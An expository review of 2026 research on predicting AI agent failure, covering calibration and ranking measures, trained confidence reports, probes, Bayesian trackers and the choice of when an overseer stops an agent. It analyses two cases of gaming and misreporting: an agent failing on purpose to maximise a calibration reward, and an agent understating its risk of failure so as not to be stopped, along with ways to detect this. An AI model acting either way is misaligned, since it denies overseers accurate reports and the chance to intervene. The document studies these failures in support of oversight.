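*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A display that showed a 10% risk of failure for every attempt at the easier task and 90% for every attempt at the harder one would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a display that always showed 50%.

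*AUROC*, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking. This display scores 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because it gives them all the same number.

Such a display is a correct posterior for someone who knows the task but has not watched the attempt. It can help an overseer choose which tasks to give the agent, but it can't show that the current attempt is going wrong.

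In the larger data sets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute a typical AUROC involved different tasks or different models. Predictors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on attempts at the same task by the same model. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when predictors scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93.

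Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, directly measured a coding agent's chance of success at many points in failed runs. At each point, they rebuilt the exact state of the agent's environment, restarted the agent repeatedly, and counted how often it passed the tests. This took an average of 331 continuations per run, so the method is mainly useful as a reference for checking displays that need less compute.

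Their results also show that the task often determined the outcome. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes.

Four AI judges then read the failed runs and named the step with the first mistake in each. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success just before and after 95 of these steps, and it did not fall at 64 of them. A monitor that points out mistakes in the text is therefore a poor substitute for one that estimates the chance of success.

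### Training each report on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report its confidence while it worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each of up to 30 steps, the model wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the attempt would succeed. The training aimed to make each number match the eventual outcome.

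Each round of training used four tasks, with six attempts at each. When an attempt ended, every step in it earned a calibration reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. The agent also earned a reward of 1 for succeeding, and training compared both rewards with their averages over the six attempts. Smaller terms rewarded the correct format and discouraged the agent from always reporting extreme values or always the same one.

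The reward for success matters because an agent can also raise its calibration reward by failing on purpose. An agent that honestly reports a chance p of success has an expected calibration reward of 1 − p(1 − p), while one that gives up and reports zero earns the full 1. With the success reward added, honest effort earns 1 + p² on average, so giving up never earns more. If the calibration reward counted double, giving up would earn more on any task with a chance of success below 50%. The trained agents succeeded in 19% to 20% of attempts, about the same as before training, so there was no sign that they had learned to give up.

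On 128 test tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. Much of this drop came from learning how rare success was. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Before training, 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failures lasted longer. Across all the agents tested, that share of steps ranged from 4.6% to 5.7%. A display that always showed the correct share for its agent would have had no calibration error and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores had the same range.

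Hathidara therefore used AUROC to separate three factors that can raise confidence in successful attempts: how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, and how far into the attempt the report comes. Each row of the table shows a different comparison.

| Comparison | Steps used | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | first three | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
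| Average confidence for different tasks | first three | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | first three | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | all | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

The step number alone predicts success well. Over all steps, a rule that gave later steps lower confidence scored 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts, while the agent's own confidence scored 0.74. The rule is useless in the first three steps, so improvements there must come from something else.

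That improvement came mainly from recognizing difficult tasks earlier. In a test where it always chose its most probable output, the untrained agent reported exactly 50% at the first step of every task. The trained agents ranked tasks better than chance at that step, before seeing the result of any action. The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task ended the same way, training pushed the agent's confidence toward that outcome at every step, which taught it how likely the task was to succeed rather than how a particular attempt was going.

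The agents did not clearly get better at predicting whether a particular attempt would succeed. Hathidara had decided in advance that the main test would compare attempts at the same task over the first three steps, and none of the four versions passed it. The test is weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In TextWorld, a second text-based environment, the same measure rose by 0.07, but a control agent that learned only to write the number in the correct format did about as well, so the cause is unclear.

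The better ranking of tasks still has some practical value. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Estimates that do not rely on the agent's own number

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarize the full record of an agent's steps with 48 statistics of its token probabilities, such as how much its confidence changed between steps. They then fit a simple regression to past outcomes. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the method had again learned mainly how rare success was. A regression fitted to a different exam, MMLU-Pro, had a calibration error of about 0.5 on HLE, so the past outcomes have to come from similar tasks.

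The method in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) needs no past outcomes. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "there are no new defects". It estimates a probability for each from evidence in the trajectory, and the software multiplies the results. On three benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 for asking the same model directly, but AUROC was no better overall. Multiplication may explain part of the calibration gain, because it lowers estimates that are usually too high. For example, five claims at 90% each give 59%.

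Both methods use the finished trajectory, so their results may not carry over to a running display. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run in correct runs, and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. Much of the useful signal therefore arrives late in the run, when stopping it saves little work.

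A model's internal activations may contain more information about success than its token probabilities do. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trained a probe to predict success from the average of a model's activations at the points where it chose its actions. Across three models and three kinds of coding task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the 48-statistic method on the same runs. Each model attempted each task only once, so every comparison was between different tasks, and the probe may have been detecting how difficult they were.

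Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to decide whether to stop a run, starting from the first round of interaction. Their rule keeps a chosen share, such as 90%, of the runs that would succeed. At 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more computing than the best rule with a single checkpoint. A signal this early may also reflect task difficulty, which is enough for saving computing.

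A Bayesian tracker can instead build up an estimate while a model is still reasoning. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) applies a two-state filter like the one for the faulty machine to written reasoning. The hidden state is whether the reasoning is reliable. The readings are signals such as token uncertainty or phrases in which the model corrects itself. The filter uses past questions to estimate how common each signal is in each state.

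When the readings were only numerical confidence scores, the filter often improved the Brier score but rarely the ranking. Phrases in the text were more useful on some problems, raising AUROC by 0.11 over the best standard method on 134 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. But on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, every version of the tracker ranked answers worse than the best standard method did.

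The tracker also treats each reading as new evidence, although successive readings come from overlapping text. Starting from 50%, three independent signals that are each three times as common in reliable reasoning as in unreliable reasoning should raise the belief to 96%. If all three come from the same sentence, it should rise only to 75%. Song and colleagues acknowledge this error, and a final calibration step can correct part of it.

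### When to stop the agent

Suppose stopping an agent causes a loss of 1, and a failure that nobody stops causes a loss of 5. If the chance of failure is p, the expected loss from letting the agent continue is 5p, so the overseer should stop it when p exceeds 20%. At a 30% chance of failure, the expected loss depends on what the display shows.

| Display | What the overseer sees | What the overseer does | Expected loss |
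|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 30% chance of failure | stops | 1.00 |
| One sample | "failure" in 30% of cases, "success" in 70% | stops only on "failure" | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| Best guess | "success" | continues | 1.50 |

Given the evidence so far, the sample is independent of the actual outcome, so an agent whose sample is "success" still fails 30% of the time. One sample does better than the best guess here, although it had the worse Brier score in the faulty-machine example. An agent that reports its best guess never warns of failure when the chance of failure is below 50%, and these costs make a 30% risk worth acting on.

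When the chance of success is 70%, the probability that five independent samples are all "success" is 0.7⁵, or 17%. An overseer who stops the agent if any of the five is "failure" has an expected loss of 1.08, close to the 1.00 from acting on the posterior. But the same rule is too cautious when the risk is low. At a 10% chance of failure, it stops the agent 41% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for letting the agent continue.

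A badly calibrated estimate can lead to a greater loss than any of these. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success before starting at 99% on average, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. An overseer who believed this figure would let every task run, for an average loss of 3.90 per task, compared with a loss of 1 per task from stopping them all.

The 20% rule assumes that the overseer has only one chance to stop the agent. Suppose the display reads 30%, and the next step will change it to either 0% or 60% with equal probability. Waiting for that step and stopping only at 60% gives an average loss of 0.50, half the loss from stopping now. If the agent can't do serious harm in the meantime, waiting is often sensible, because signals about a particular attempt tend to improve late in a run.

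Stopping or redirecting an agent can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and others in which a monitor predicted failures well on recorded runs, but acting on its predictions lowered the success rate because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### Samples that repeat each other

The 17% figure assumes that the five samples are independent. If all five are copies of one draw, they miss the failure 70% of the time, and the expected loss returns to 1.35. If they are copies in half of all cases and independent in the rest, they miss it 43% of the time. A model that gives its best guess on every call, as GPT-4o did in Jang and colleagues' experiments, misses it every time.

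King and colleagues tested this approach with a recent model. They sampled ten true-or-false verdicts on whether an agent had succeeded and used the share of "true" verdicts as the confidence. They scored the decisions an overseer would make using this confidence at many levels of risk, on a scale where never accepting the agent's work scores zero. The ten verdicts scored between −7.6 and −13.9 on the three benchmarks, while asking the same model for a probability scored between −0.6 and 0.3. This is probably because ten verdicts from one model are often identical, so work that may be wrong can get a confidence of 100%.

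Predictions from different models are not necessarily independent either. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, three models from different companies predicted whether a task would succeed before work began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### An agent that gains by continuing

An agent's report can also become less honest if the agent benefits from not being stopped. Suppose it pays the Brier penalty for its stated risk of failure and earns a bonus b whenever that risk is too low for the overseer to stop it. If its true belief is p, reporting just under 20% adds about (p − 0.2)² to its expected penalty, so understating the risk pays whenever

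(p − 0.2)² < b.

A bonus of 0.01 is enough for an agent to hide risks of up to 30%, and a bonus of 0.25 raises that limit to 70%. The scoring rule is still proper, but honest reports no longer maximize the total reward.

This kind of understatement can be detected because reports cluster just below the threshold and those attempts fail more often than reported. With a bonus of 0.25 and true risks spread evenly between 20% and 70%, 45% of the understated cases fail. Higher reports are harder to check because the overseer stops those attempts and never learns how they would have ended. One solution is to let a small random share of them continue where a failure would do little harm. Another is to restart the agent from saved states in a test environment, as Shen and colleagues did, which measures how often it fails without relying on its report.

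### How people use the number

The calculations above assume that an overseer applies the right threshold to the displayed number, but people may not do so. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 people made decisions with an AI's help, and compares five ways of communicating the AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy, which the researchers describe as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. An overall figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help people decide which recommendations to reject.

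People did make better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one. This helped most when the AI was confident but wrong. The equivalent for an agent would be showing how often it succeeded on similar tasks after giving a similar report. This is the conversion from label to frequency recommended in the first section for any screen that doesn't show a posterior.

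Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot assessed its own abilities before starting a task. These assessments helped operators decide when to let the robot work alone and when to take over, and improved the team's performance. The experiments do not show that reports during a task would have the same effect. The eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* were least reliable about their progress late in a task, when an operator would have the least time to correct a mistake.

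In the study of 272 people, those who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI any better, so asking users whether a display is clear or helpful is a poor way to evaluate it. A better test is to give different groups different displays and compare the losses from their decisions.
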